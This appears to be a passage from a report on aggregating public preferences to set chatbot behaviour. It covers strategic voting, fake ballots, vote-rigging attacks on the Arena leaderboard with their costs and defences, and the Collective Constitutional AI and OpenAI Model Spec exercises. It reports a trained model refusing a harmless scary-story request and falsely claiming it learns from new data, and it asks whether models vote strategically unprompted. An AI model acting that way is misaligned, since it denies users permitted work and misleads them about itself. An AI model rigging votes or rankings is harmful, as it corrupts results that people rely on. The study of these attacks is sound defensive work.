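Letting users choose works best when the consequences fall mainly on them. If a fifth of the public thought a chatbot should help people spy on their partners, proportional selection might give that group its own version, but the partners would be harmed. Rules about harm to others have to apply to everyone, so the developer needs a single rule with broad support.

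Political answers fall in between, because they affect how people vote as well as what they read. Halpern and colleagues keep the number of reward models small partly to avoid echo chambers. They also say a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often safer on highly contested questions, but they warn that wording that seems neutral can hide a bias.

For the 100 voters, bridging gives a reasonable default. Suppose each person supports their top two options, and the developer groups people by first choice. Group-aware consensus is then 0.47 for B, 0.28 for A and 0.01 for C. The developer could make B the default, record the case for A as a minority text and let users ask for the evidence directly. The 18 people who like B least could then get their second choice or better by asking, but they would have to know that they can ask.

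## Manipulation by voters, outsiders and organisers

So far, the 100 voters have all been real people who each filled in one ballot honestly, and the developer has run the vote in good faith. A voter, an outsider or the organiser can break these conditions, sometimes with only a few ballots.

### Voters who misreport their preferences

Strategic voting, familiar from plurality elections, means casting a ballot that differs from one's real preferences to get a better result. Under plurality, option C, the chatbot with opinions, wins with 36 first choices to A's 33, which is the worst result for the 18 voters who rank the options B, A, C. If four of them vote for A instead of B, A wins 37 to 36.

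The Borda count encourages a different tactic, known as burying, in which voters rank their favourite's strongest rival last. B wins the honest count, but the 33 voters who rank A, B, C would rather have A. Each of them who moves B below C takes one point from B and gives it to C:

| A-first voters who bury B | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 113 | 85 | B |
| 12 | 102 | 101 | 97 | A |
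| 16 | 102 | 97 | 101 | A |
| 18 | 102 | 95 | 103 | C |

The tactic works if 12 to 16 of them use it. If 17 do, A and C tie, and if 18 or more do, C wins, which is their worst option. So they need a good idea of how everyone else will vote and how many on their own side will join in. The tactic can also fail if the other side retaliates. If 12 voters bury B and five of the voters who rank B, A, C bury A in return, C wins with 102 points to B's 101 and A's 97, although both groups like C least.

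Pairwise comparisons offer the same opportunity. A supporter of A who is shown B and C can pick C, which lowers B's score. Reward training ranks responses much as Borda does, so a rater can help a favourite response through comparisons that don't include it.

Rules based on head-to-head majorities are vulnerable too. Under minimax, the option with the smallest worst defeat wins. If everyone votes honestly, A wins because it loses to neither B nor C. But if three of the 18 voters who prefer B, then A, then C falsely rank A last, C beats A by 52 to 48. A's worst defeat is now by four votes, while B's is still its two-vote loss to A, so B, the three voters' first choice, wins.

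### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the counting rule cannot get rid of this problem entirely. Their theorem covers any rule that meets these conditions:

- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- No voter is a dictator, whose first choice wins whatever the others do.

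For every such rule, there is some set of ballots with which one voter can get a better result by misreporting.

We can't tell from the theorem how common those ballots are. Under elimination, no group in the 100-ballot example can replace A with an option they all prefer, unless a tie for last place is broken in their favour. With other ballots a group could do this, but elimination does seem harder to manipulate than Borda. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and elimination was comparatively hard.

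*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites research on real elections in two Pacific island states. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented effective strategic voting there. Nauru gives one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. Its voters try the same tactics, apparently with much less success.

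Nauru's rule would not protect the 100 voters, though. B wins the honest count by only 62.5 points to 61.3, so eight voters can elect A by burying B. The rule helps more on long lists. Suppose a voter moves a rival from second place to last on a list of ten. Under Borda, the rival loses 89% of the points that separate first place from last, but only 44% under Nauru's rule.

An organiser can remove the incentive to lie by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. With only two options and a majority vote, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Another way is to use random dictatorship, in which one ballot drawn at random decides the result. Voters then have no reason to misreport, because a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and if it is drawn, its first choice wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues use random dictatorship as their main example of a *strategyproof* rule, one under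 which nobody can gain by misreporting. In the running example, however, it would select C 36% of the time, although 51 of the 100 voters rank C last.

The remaining way to prevent this manipulation is to ask a question whose possible answers lie on a line, where each person has a favourite point and likes a result less the further it is from that point. Suppose five people say how firmly a chatbot should take sides, on a scale from 0 to 10, and answer 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. If the median is used, the result is 5. The person who wants 8 can't raise the median by answering 10, but would raise the average from 5.4 to 5.8. Options A, B and C don't fit on such a line, because whichever one goes in the middle, at least 18 voters rank it last, and nobody with preferences of this kind would rank the middle option last.

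### One dishonest rater

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people who rate a model's responses can manipulate two training methods designed for raters who disagree by misreporting their preferences.

One of their examples has only two raters, the first of whom cares only about warmth and the second only about accuracy. Response P scores 0.5 on both qualities, while Q scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on accuracy. If both raters are honest, P gives a total satisfaction of 1 and Q gives 0.75, so the method chooses P. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like warmth, the reported total for P falls to 0.5, below Q's 0.75, and the method chooses Q. The first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

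In the worst case, one dishonest rater can reduce average satisfaction almost to zero, however many raters there are and even when a nearly ideal model is available. The proof uses a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates about a quality nobody cares about. But a real rater would need to know a lot about the method and the other raters to do this.

Full protection against manipulation can also greatly reduce average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, or less. Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot and selects that person's favourite, is an example. If 100 people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody, random dictatorship still selects somebody's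 favourite. The average satisfaction is then 0.01 instead of 0.99.

They therefore propose a method that leaves only a small incentive to lie:

1. The developer estimates from each rater's own comparisons how much that rater wants each quality, with a margin of error.
2. For each quality, the developer takes the median across raters. If three raters give accuracy weights of 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1. It stays at 1 if the first rater claims −1, while the average would fall from 0.67 to 0.33.
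3. The developer considers all the medians that the margins of error allow and chooses the model that does best in the least favourable case.

With high probability, the most that rater $i$ can gain by misreporting is

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of qualities, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails and $c$ is a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is larger when the rater's comparisons say little about some of the models that training could produce. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the limit.

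The method assumes that the developer can adjust each quality without affecting the others, so it doesn't cover a case in which more detail always means a longer answer. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If 51 people give a quality a weight of 0 and 49 give it a weight of 1, the median is 0. The guarantee of good average results relies on the median being close to the average, which isn't true in this case.

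The method may also need far more data. Even if all $k$ raters want the same thing, the proven upper limit on its error is $k$ times as high as for a single rater, and lowering it to the single-rater level would take $k^2$ times as many comparisons from each rater. The method may perform better than these limits in practice, but the study includes no experiments to test this.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* offers only partial protection against manipulation. The paper assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives the group's favourite response, and shows that a group then does best to name its true favourite first. The group may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking, but only up to a limit.

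Another approach is to pay raters in a way that rewards honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions payment schemes that can encourage truthful answers to subjective questions, even when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A few pounds is also unlikely to influence someone who wants to change how a chatbot discusses politics.

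Developers could instead train a counting rule to resist manipulation, by searching for lies that would benefit a voter and penalising the rule for each one found. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns, in a discussion of auctions, that a weak search can miss such lies, making the trained rule look safer than it is.

### Whether language models vote strategically

When a developer trains a model on a constitution, language models already compare responses on people's behalf, and voters can ask a chatbot how to fill in a ballot. If models vote strategically, or advise people to, everyone can use a tactic that used to require expertise.

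There is not yet direct evidence on whether language models vote strategically. In June 2026, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published a test of this but no results from language models, and they found no earlier peer-reviewed study that had measured it. The test consists of 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options, and covers plurality, Borda, elimination, Copeland and approval voting, in which people tick every option they accept. The model gets one voter's true preferences, the other four ballots, the counting rule and the order for breaking ties, and must hand in a ballot. A program tried every possible ballot and found that lying would help in exactly half of the elections.

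In those 300 elections, an honest voter never improves the result, a voter who fills in the ballot at random improves it 22% of the time, and a perfect strategist always does. A model would have to do much better than 22% to show any skill. The plan is to give each model four instructions, including one to vote honestly and one to get the best possible winner.

Models can probably manipulate these elections, since there are at most 120 rankings to try and a model that can write code could check them all. What a model does when nobody has asked it to vote strategically is more important. The test can measure this, but only when the model knows all the other ballots, which real voters almost never do.

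### Fake voters

An outsider may find it easier to add ballots than to persuade voters to change theirs. Fake voters are several accounts controlled by one person or program. If six of them rank A, C, B, A gets 114 Borda points and beats B's 113. The number needed depends on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | Honest winner | Fewest fake ballots that change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | C | 4 |
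| Borda | B | 6 |
| Elimination | A | 3 |
| Copeland | A | 2 |

These numbers depend on how close the example's result is under each rule, so they don't show that Borda is generally safer. A strategyproof rule doesn't protect against fake ballots either. Under random dictatorship, six fake ballots for A raise its chance of winning from 33% to 37%, and each additional one raises it further.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of an attack on a public ranking of AI models. In slightly simplified form, it is

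$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, $m$ is the number allowed per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. In a vote with one ballot per account, $m$ is 1, so six fake ballots require six accounts. If an email address is enough to open an account, this costs almost nothing.

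### What attacks on leaderboards cost

Researchers have studied fake votes most closely on Arena, the website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They simulated the attacks on copies of past votes and left the real ranking alone:

| Study | Past votes | Manipulated votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* | About 1.7 million | 163 to 3,125 | One place up or down among the top five |
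| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 20,000 | About ten places up on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Under 2,000 | Two or three places up for many models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 20 places up |

The first study estimates the cost at about $440 if the website has no defences. It states that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the cases it reports took 1,236 and 3,125. The attacker would also have to go through many comparisons without the target model, so a one-place move took between 10,000 and 196,000 comparisons. Arena already had some protection against automated voting, and its developers said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

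The second study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), found that an attack needs fewer votes if it also uses comparisons that don't include the model being promoted. In Fleisig and colleagues' tests on a smaller set of votes, such comparisons could also change a model's rank, and submitting copies of other models could lift it by up to 15 places. The number of votes an attacker needs rises roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a leaderboard with more votes is safer, but not dramatically so.

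These studies also tested or costed several defences:

- *Logging in* with an email address, phone number or social media account makes each account more expensive. It may also change who takes part and how they behave once they are no longer anonymous.
- *Limits on votes per account* force an attacker to open more accounts, but a strict limit also turns away enthusiastic honest users.
- *Requiring a new prompt each time* would add about $2.20 per action. At that price, the 45,000 comparisons needed to move the second-placed model to first would cost about $99,000.
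- *Publishing slightly inaccurate scores* makes it easier to spot attackers who copy the public ranking to look normal. The more inaccurate the scores, the better this works and the less useful the ranking becomes.
- *Discarding surprising votes* removes votes for a model that past results say should lose. In Min and colleagues' simulations, the strictest filter cut the gain from an attack from about ten places to six or seven.
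- *Giving low-ranked models less weight* cut the largest gain from copies from 15 places to eight in Fleisig and colleagues' tests, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Leaderboards and votes on values can both use pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model, and both are open to manipulation if anyone can take part. A vote on values is easier to attack in one respect, because attackers can see the options, whereas on Arena they first have to work out which models wrote the answers. Such a vote may also have only a few hundred voters, so a handful of fake ballots can affect the result.

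But leaderboards rank well over 100 models, many of them nearly tied, so a jump of ten places may reflect a small change in score. To change the result of a vote on three rules, an attacker has to overturn a majority. Leaderboards also need a constant supply of public votes, whereas the organiser of a one-off vote can invite 1,000 people and accept only their ballots.

Some defences against manipulation of model rankings do not suit votes on values. Discarding surprising votes may be reasonable if most people agree on which of two models is better. In a vote on values, though, a surprising vote may be an honest minority opinion, and discarding it would remove a view the organiser wanted to hear.

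### Attacks on a living constitution

A written constitution that people can keep amending gives attackers more time and more ways to manipulate it. Beltoft and colleagues simulated such a constitution with 1,000 citizens, some of them acting in bad faith, and a committee of 50 that decides which provisions to adopt. Developers hold half the committee seats, and citizens chosen at random hold the rest. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose a provision and others claim that existing provisions are contested.

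The simulated attackers either propose harmful provisions, which the paper calls *capture*, or flood the committee with false claims of disagreement, which it calls *dilution*. A run counts as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions are harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded until the share of attackers among citizens exceeded 55% for capture, 80% for dilution and 65% for a mixture of the two.

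These figures depend on every developer on the committee being honest. An honest member backs a harmful provision by mistake 15% of the time, and a bad member backs it 95% of the time. With 25 honest developers, the average harmful provision gets half the votes only when about 88% of citizens are bad, compared with about 44% without developers. Some runs fail at lower percentages because of chance in the draw and the voting.

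Beltoft and colleagues varied the number of developer seats under the mixed attack. When at least three quarters of the citizens were bad, the median share of harmless provisions was 0% with a quarter of the seats held by developers, 58% with half and 100% with three quarters. When developers hold three quarters of the seats, citizens can never form a majority, whether they are bad or honest. The researchers acknowledge that giving developers seats as a protection reduces citizens' power. It also offers no protection if the developers themselves want to steer the result.

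The median run can also be misleading. When 60% of citizens attempted capture, 98% of provisions in the median run were still harmless, but more than a quarter of runs failed.

Flooding mainly kept good text out of the constitution rather than putting harmful text in. On average, 2,737 items were still waiting at the end of a dilution run, compared with 444 under capture. Only 40% of harmless proposals were adopted in time, compared with 67% under capture. Even with no bad actors, 465 items were left in the queue because the committee could handle only 20 per round. An organiser who opens a constitution to public proposals should therefore hire enough reviewers to handle honest participants before worrying about hostile ones.

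### Persuasion before the vote

An outsider can also try to change what people want, without tampering with the ballots or the count. In a close vote, a few converts are enough. If two of the 51 voters who prefer A to B change their minds, B has the majority. Overturning B's 64–36 lead over C would take 15 converts.

An organiser can see an open advertising campaign, but would find it much harder to notice persuasion in private conversations with other people or a chatbot.

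The organiser can't ban persuasion, because participants are supposed to listen to arguments and change their minds. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls such open debate a feature of a healthy democracy and contrasts it with disinformation and propaganda, for which people increasingly use AI. But people can win an open debate through money and reach as easily as through good reasons.

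The organiser's own tools can also influence voters. In the Inclusive.AI experiment, participants talked to a chatbot before they voted, and in the moral graph trial, GPT-4 wrote the stories that participants judged. If a developer's model explains the options in a vote on how that model should behave, the developer is briefing voters on a decision in which it has a stake. The organiser can test for influence by randomly assigning voters to use the chatbot, read a briefing written by people on different sides, or receive no briefing. If the groups vote very differently, the briefing has affected the result.

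### Organisers who steer the result

Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes a society's combined values in a direction the person acting prefers. He sorts the methods by the decisions every organiser has to make: whose views count, how to find out what those people value, and how to combine the answers. Each decision has several defensible options, so an organiser can work out which produces the result they want, adopt it, and then defend it on principle.

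The designer of a vote could easily change the result among the 100 voters. A leads B by 51 to 49, but a screening question about familiarity with AI would reverse that majority if it removed three more supporters of A than of B. The ballot instructions can also change the result, since C leads if voters tick one option and B leads if they tick two. Baum also warns about loaded questions and lists that leave out options people want.

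The organiser can also choose how to group the voters, as politicians do when they draw electoral districts to suit their party, a practice called gerrymandering. Suppose the organiser divides the 100 people into five panels of 20 and gives each panel one vote between A and B:

| Panel | Prefer A | Prefer B | Panel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | B |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | B |
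| 4 | 8 | 12 | B |
| 5 | 7 | 13 | B |

B wins by four panels to one, although most people prefer A. This could also happen by accident in a vote that counts countries instead of people.

Some manipulation happens after the organiser has set the rules. Baum's examples from elections include telling opponents the wrong date, discouraging them from voting and refusing employees time off to vote. Outsiders can also hack the system that counts the votes or deceive the staff who run it.

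For very powerful AI systems, Baum considers much more extreme possibilities. If such a system followed the values of everyone alive, a state could change its behaviour by killing people who disagreed. A chatbot's default behaviour matters too little to justify a war, but the example shows why a vote can't be the only standard for judging how people influence the vote, since those killed would no longer be counted.

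Manipulation in Baum's broad sense is not always bad. For example, the campaign for women's suffrage changed whose views counted, and ethics teaching changes what students value. To judge an action, Baum suggests asking whether the society's existing decisions allow it, whether it makes the process more representative, and whether it is acceptable on independent ethical grounds. People can still disagree about how these tests apply, particularly the second, since those who disagree about a result tend to disagree about whether the process was representative.

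Baum compares the worst case to authoritarian governments that hold elections to look legitimate. A company could likewise point to a vote it had designed to produce the answer it wanted. He thinks this risk may justify choosing a different ethical basis for AI, or using votes only within limits set by other principles. He acknowledges that the designers of those alternatives can be just as biased.

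### Defences and what they cost

| Route | Warning sign | Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic ballots | One side ranks its main rival last far more often than in a survey that doesn't count | A rule that is harder to exploit, and no running totals | Less information for voters, and possibly less influence for strong minorities |
| Fake voters | Sudden bursts of new accounts, or many identical ballots | Identity checks or an invited sample | Some real people are excluded |
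| Flooding | A growing queue, or many weak claims from a few accounts | Limits per person and more reviewers | Staff time, and less room for active honest participants |
| Persuasion | Voters who saw different briefings vote differently | Several briefings, assigned at random | A larger sample |
| The organiser's choices | The sample, the question or the rule changes after ballots arrive | Rules fixed in advance and published ballots | Less freedom to correct mistakes, and less privacy |

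The warning signs justify an investigation but don't prove manipulation. Ballots ranking three options will often be identical because only six rankings are possible, and voters who rank their favourite's main rival last may honestly dislike it.

Identity checks are most useful in votes open to everyone. They make it harder for one person to cast extra ballots, but they exclude people without the right documents and may discourage people who don't want an AI company to know their political views. An independent organisation could check identities and pass only anonymous ballots to the developer, but this would cost more and voters would have to trust the organisation.

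An invited sample protects better against fake voters than open sign-up, because an attacker can't join just by opening an account. But it excludes most people, and the organiser has to trust whoever does the recruiting. If a survey company's panel contains fake members, they will be invited along with the real ones. Even a sample made up entirely of real people can vote strategically, for example by ranking a rival option lower than they really would.

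Robust counting limits the influence of any one ballot, usually by giving less weight to extreme views. This helps against voters who exaggerate but is unfair to those who sincerely hold extreme views, and organisers can't tell the two apart from the ballots alone. It works best for questions with a natural scale, such as how firmly an AI system should take sides, where the median is easy to explain.

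If the organiser publishes every ballot, outsiders can recount the vote and try other voting rules. But rankings of long lists can identify people, because so many orders are possible. Someone who wanted to buy a vote could ask for an unusual order of the lower places and look for it in the published ballots. The organiser can avoid this by publishing only how many voters preferred each option to each other option. Outsiders can use those totals to recount the vote under Borda, Copeland or minimax, but not under plurality or elimination. An independent auditor could check the full ballots in private.

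Fixing the voting rule in advance prevents the organiser from choosing a winner after seeing the ballots, but it also lets voters plan around the rule. Keeping the rule secret would make burying harder but would remove the main protection against manipulation by the organiser. For a company running a vote on its own product, secrecy is the worse choice, because one organiser can change the result alone, while strategic voters have to coordinate.

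The organiser can also publish the smallest number of extra ballots that would have changed the winner, which is six for the Borda count in the example. If the organiser could not verify ten of the voters, the result is too close to rely on, even without evidence that anyone cheated.

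## Turning the result into model behaviour

After the votes are counted, the developer still has to turn the winning options into something a model can learn from. Two exercises completed most of this process. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles that Americans had voted on. In 2025, OpenAI used rankings from about 1,000 people to propose changes to its Model Spec. In both cases, staff made many of the decisions about how to turn the public's choices into the final text.

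### From 275 statements to 75 clauses

The 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Huang and colleagues then wrote the public constitution in four steps:

1. They used Polis to divide the participants into two opinion groups and calculated each statement's group-aware consensus, the bridging score that multiplies the groups' shares of agreement. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.
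2. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own list of principles and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
3. They merged statements that expressed the same idea. Three people did this independently and then agreed on a common version.
4. They turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two responses, the form that the training method uses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

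The researchers matched the length of Anthropic's text because they thought this made training more likely to work. They acknowledge that there was no true threshold. With two groups, a score of 0.723 corresponds to about 85% agreement in each, while the median statement had about 84%. If all the votes were on the 275 statements left after moderation, each statement received about 139 votes, or 70 per group if the groups were equal in size. A score near the cut-off then has a margin of error of about 0.1, so many of the statements were included or excluded by chance.

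Nine of the researchers' 21 seed statements appear in recognisable form in the constitution. A little under half of all statements passed the cut-off, so the seeds did about as well as the others.

The researchers had marked eight of the seeds as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy. The only clear counterpart to any of the eight in the constitution is a clause against spreading conspiracy theories. One seed put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed because the two opinion groups did not agree on them. The bridging score therefore removed the questions a developer most needed answered.

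This also affects how to read the researchers' finding that participants mostly agreed with one another. They measured the division over a statement as

$$1 - |a - d|,$$

where $a$ is the share of voters who agreed and $d$ the share who disagreed. An even split gives 1 and unanimity gives 0. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement gets if 80% agree, 5% disagree and 15% pass. But few people would vote against honesty or respect, and a list with many such statements will show little division whatever people think about harder questions.

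The constitution would not settle the dispute among the 100 voters either. One clause favours facts over opinion, which supports A, and another favours reflecting all sides, which supports B, so the constitution clearly counts against only C, the chatbot with opinions.

### Testing the public constitution

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both started from the same model and used the same human feedback, prompts, number of training steps and random seeds. One learned from the 75 public clauses and the other from Anthropic's standard constitution, a list of 58 principles. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public text put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

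| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The public constitution did not make the model less capable. Only the last gap stands out, and it is small, since a lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons. This score is called harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, so it is unclear which model people found safer.

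The public model did better on a test of social bias. The test gives a model too little information to answer a question about people and checks whether it relies on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. The researchers suggest that the clauses on accessibility may explain the relatively large improvement on disability.

The public model's better score on the bias test is the best evidence that the vote improved anything, but the model may have scored better because it was more cautious. In another test, which compares a model's answers with American opinion surveys, it refused more often to give an opinion. The right response on the bias test is usually that the question can't be answered, so a more cautious model would score better whatever its constitution contains about fairness. The researchers also trained only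 one model on each constitution, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Because of its refusals, a model trained on principles chosen by Americans matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. This is not necessarily a failure, because people can hold strong political opinions and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

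The public model was more forthcoming than the standard model on questions with a factual answer. It explained why the moon landings were real, while the standard model declined to take a view. When asked about climate change, it refused to judge but reported the scientific consensus that the change is real and caused by humans.

### What rewording did to the rules

Some of the public model's behaviour probably came from how staff worded the clauses. Someone who agrees that an AI should be respectful is setting a minimum, but a model told to choose the *most* respectful response has to maximise respect, even if the answer gets worse in other ways.

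One clause reads "Choose the response that is least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. People who voted for the underlying statement may have wanted a chatbot that doesn't frighten its users, but they probably didn't want it to refuse requests for scary stories.

Another clause favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it got smarter with more data. The standard model replied, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training. Moderators had removed other statements that changing the constitution could not achieve, such as one about keeping up with current events, but they kept this one. Training then rewarded answers that made the model sound as if it was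 learning.

The clauses can also conflict. One favours the response most likely to go along with questions "without filter", while another favours the least toxic one. Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model. They also gave every clause the same weight, so an idea that barely passed the cut-off counted as much as the most popular one.

### OpenAI's rankings and the Model Spec

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, rather than voting on rules. They also explained their rankings, which also became part of the CoVal data. OpenAI generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. About a third of participants lived in the United States. All had to read English, but they could write their reasons in their own language.

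To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a model that uses the Spec to rank the same four responses. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements were about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

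The 80% is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems. If the company counted agreement over pairs of responses, choosing at random would reach 50%. More importantly, GPT-5 had learned from data on human preferences, as the company acknowledges. It may have matched the participants because it could predict what people like, whatever the Spec contained. The company could test this simply by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec, or with some of its rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original figure would be no evidence that people support the rules.

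OpenAI then drew up proposals from the largest gaps, in two ways:

- **Automated.** A model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested them with the ranker. It kept the changes that brought the ranker closer to the participants.
- **Led by a researcher.** A member of staff read the feedback and drafted changes. A model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported each one.

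The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, for example that people would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the automated method could process feedback from a million people, which is more than one researcher can read. Its proposals depend on how one model interprets the Spec, though, and using a different ranker might reveal different gaps.

Internal reviewers made the final decisions. They weighed the proposals against safety policy, changes already under way and risks that can't be seen in any single conversation. OpenAI distinguished *clarifications*, which bring the wording closer to a principle it already holds, from *changes of principle*. It was less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority.

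OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the text of one adopted clarification. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, party or politician.

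OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that participants supported, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another summary of the same announcement. The company rejected political content tailored more closely to its audience because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, which it already favoured in principle, until it had done more research and product work.

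The company gave a good reason for rejecting tailored political content. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt doesn't see what happens when a campaign sends a different message to each of a million voters. But the company gave this reason after seeing the result, and it kept its own principle on politics where participants wanted a different one.

The case of erotica shows how little settled authority such a ranking has. OpenAI concedes that participants judged it without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company's advisers on well-being later raised both concerns. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers* describes a meeting in January 2026 at which OpenAI told them it was going ahead with erotic chats, and they unanimously objected. By March, OpenAI had delayed the launch, citing other priorities, though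 people familiar with the matter also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. At one point, the system for estimating users' ages had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI was free to overrule both its advisers and the public, which had leaned towards allowing erotica.

### Decisions that voters did not make

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 exercise |
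|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Staff chose American adults familiar with generative AI | Staff chose English readers in 19 countries |
| What they judged | Staff wrote the seeds and moderated the list | Staff chose the prompts, and models wrote the responses |
| Which results mattered | Staff chose the bridging score and the cut-off | A model's reading of the Spec determined where the gaps were |
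| The wording | Staff merged and reworded statements | A researcher or a model drafted changes, and staff revised them |
| Conflicts between rules | Staff left them to the trained model | Internal reviewers weighed them |
| Whether to use the result | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Somebody has to make most of these decisions, and both teams were fairly open about them. Huang and colleagues had several people merge statements independently so that no one person's reading prevailed. But participants did not confirm the final wording in either exercise. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and accepts that its proposals may not match what participants meant.

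### Tracing votes into today's documents

The influence of either exercise on the documents that companies now use is hard to trace. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released. The model trained on all 75 clauses was for research. About half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's earlier text, so finding a similar idea in its 2026 constitution would not prove that the vote had put it there.

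OpenAI names "democratic inputs" as one source of changes to the Model Spec, along with feedback forms, public criticism and problems that its staff find. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company presented the October 2026 version as part of its work on applying human values in unfamiliar situations. Infobae reported that OpenAI also asked the public for opinions on the five values and the trade-offs between them. This is a request for comments, not a vote, and staff can interpret the comments as they like. It is unclear from these accounts whether a public vote shaped the new version.

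Wording that came out of the 2025 rankings may have survived in the updated Model Spec. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But the comparison shows that rules can easily disappear. OpenAI removed whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it treated as style guidance, and moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override.

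A developer could alter the effect of a rule that had won a vote by editing its text, or by changing its authority and leaving the text as it was. To let outsiders check for this, the developer could publish the votes behind each clause and record every later change to the clause's text or authority.

### Advisory and binding votes

Both companies kept the right to ignore the result. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power an organisation has handed over. It resembles the levels of automation for self-driving cars and runs from 0 to 5. For the vote on A, B and C, the levels would look like this:

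| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer chooses an option by itself. |
| 1 | People vote, and the developer does what it likes with the result. |
| 2 | The winning rule takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set beforehand. |
| 3 | The winning rule takes effect without a veto, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed scope. |
| 4 | A set event, such as the release of a new model, also triggers a new binding vote automatically. |
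| 5 | Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how votes take place. |

Collective Constitutional AI reached level 1. Ovadya and colleagues write that it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how to merge, reword and accept or reject statements. OpenAI's exercise also fits level 1.

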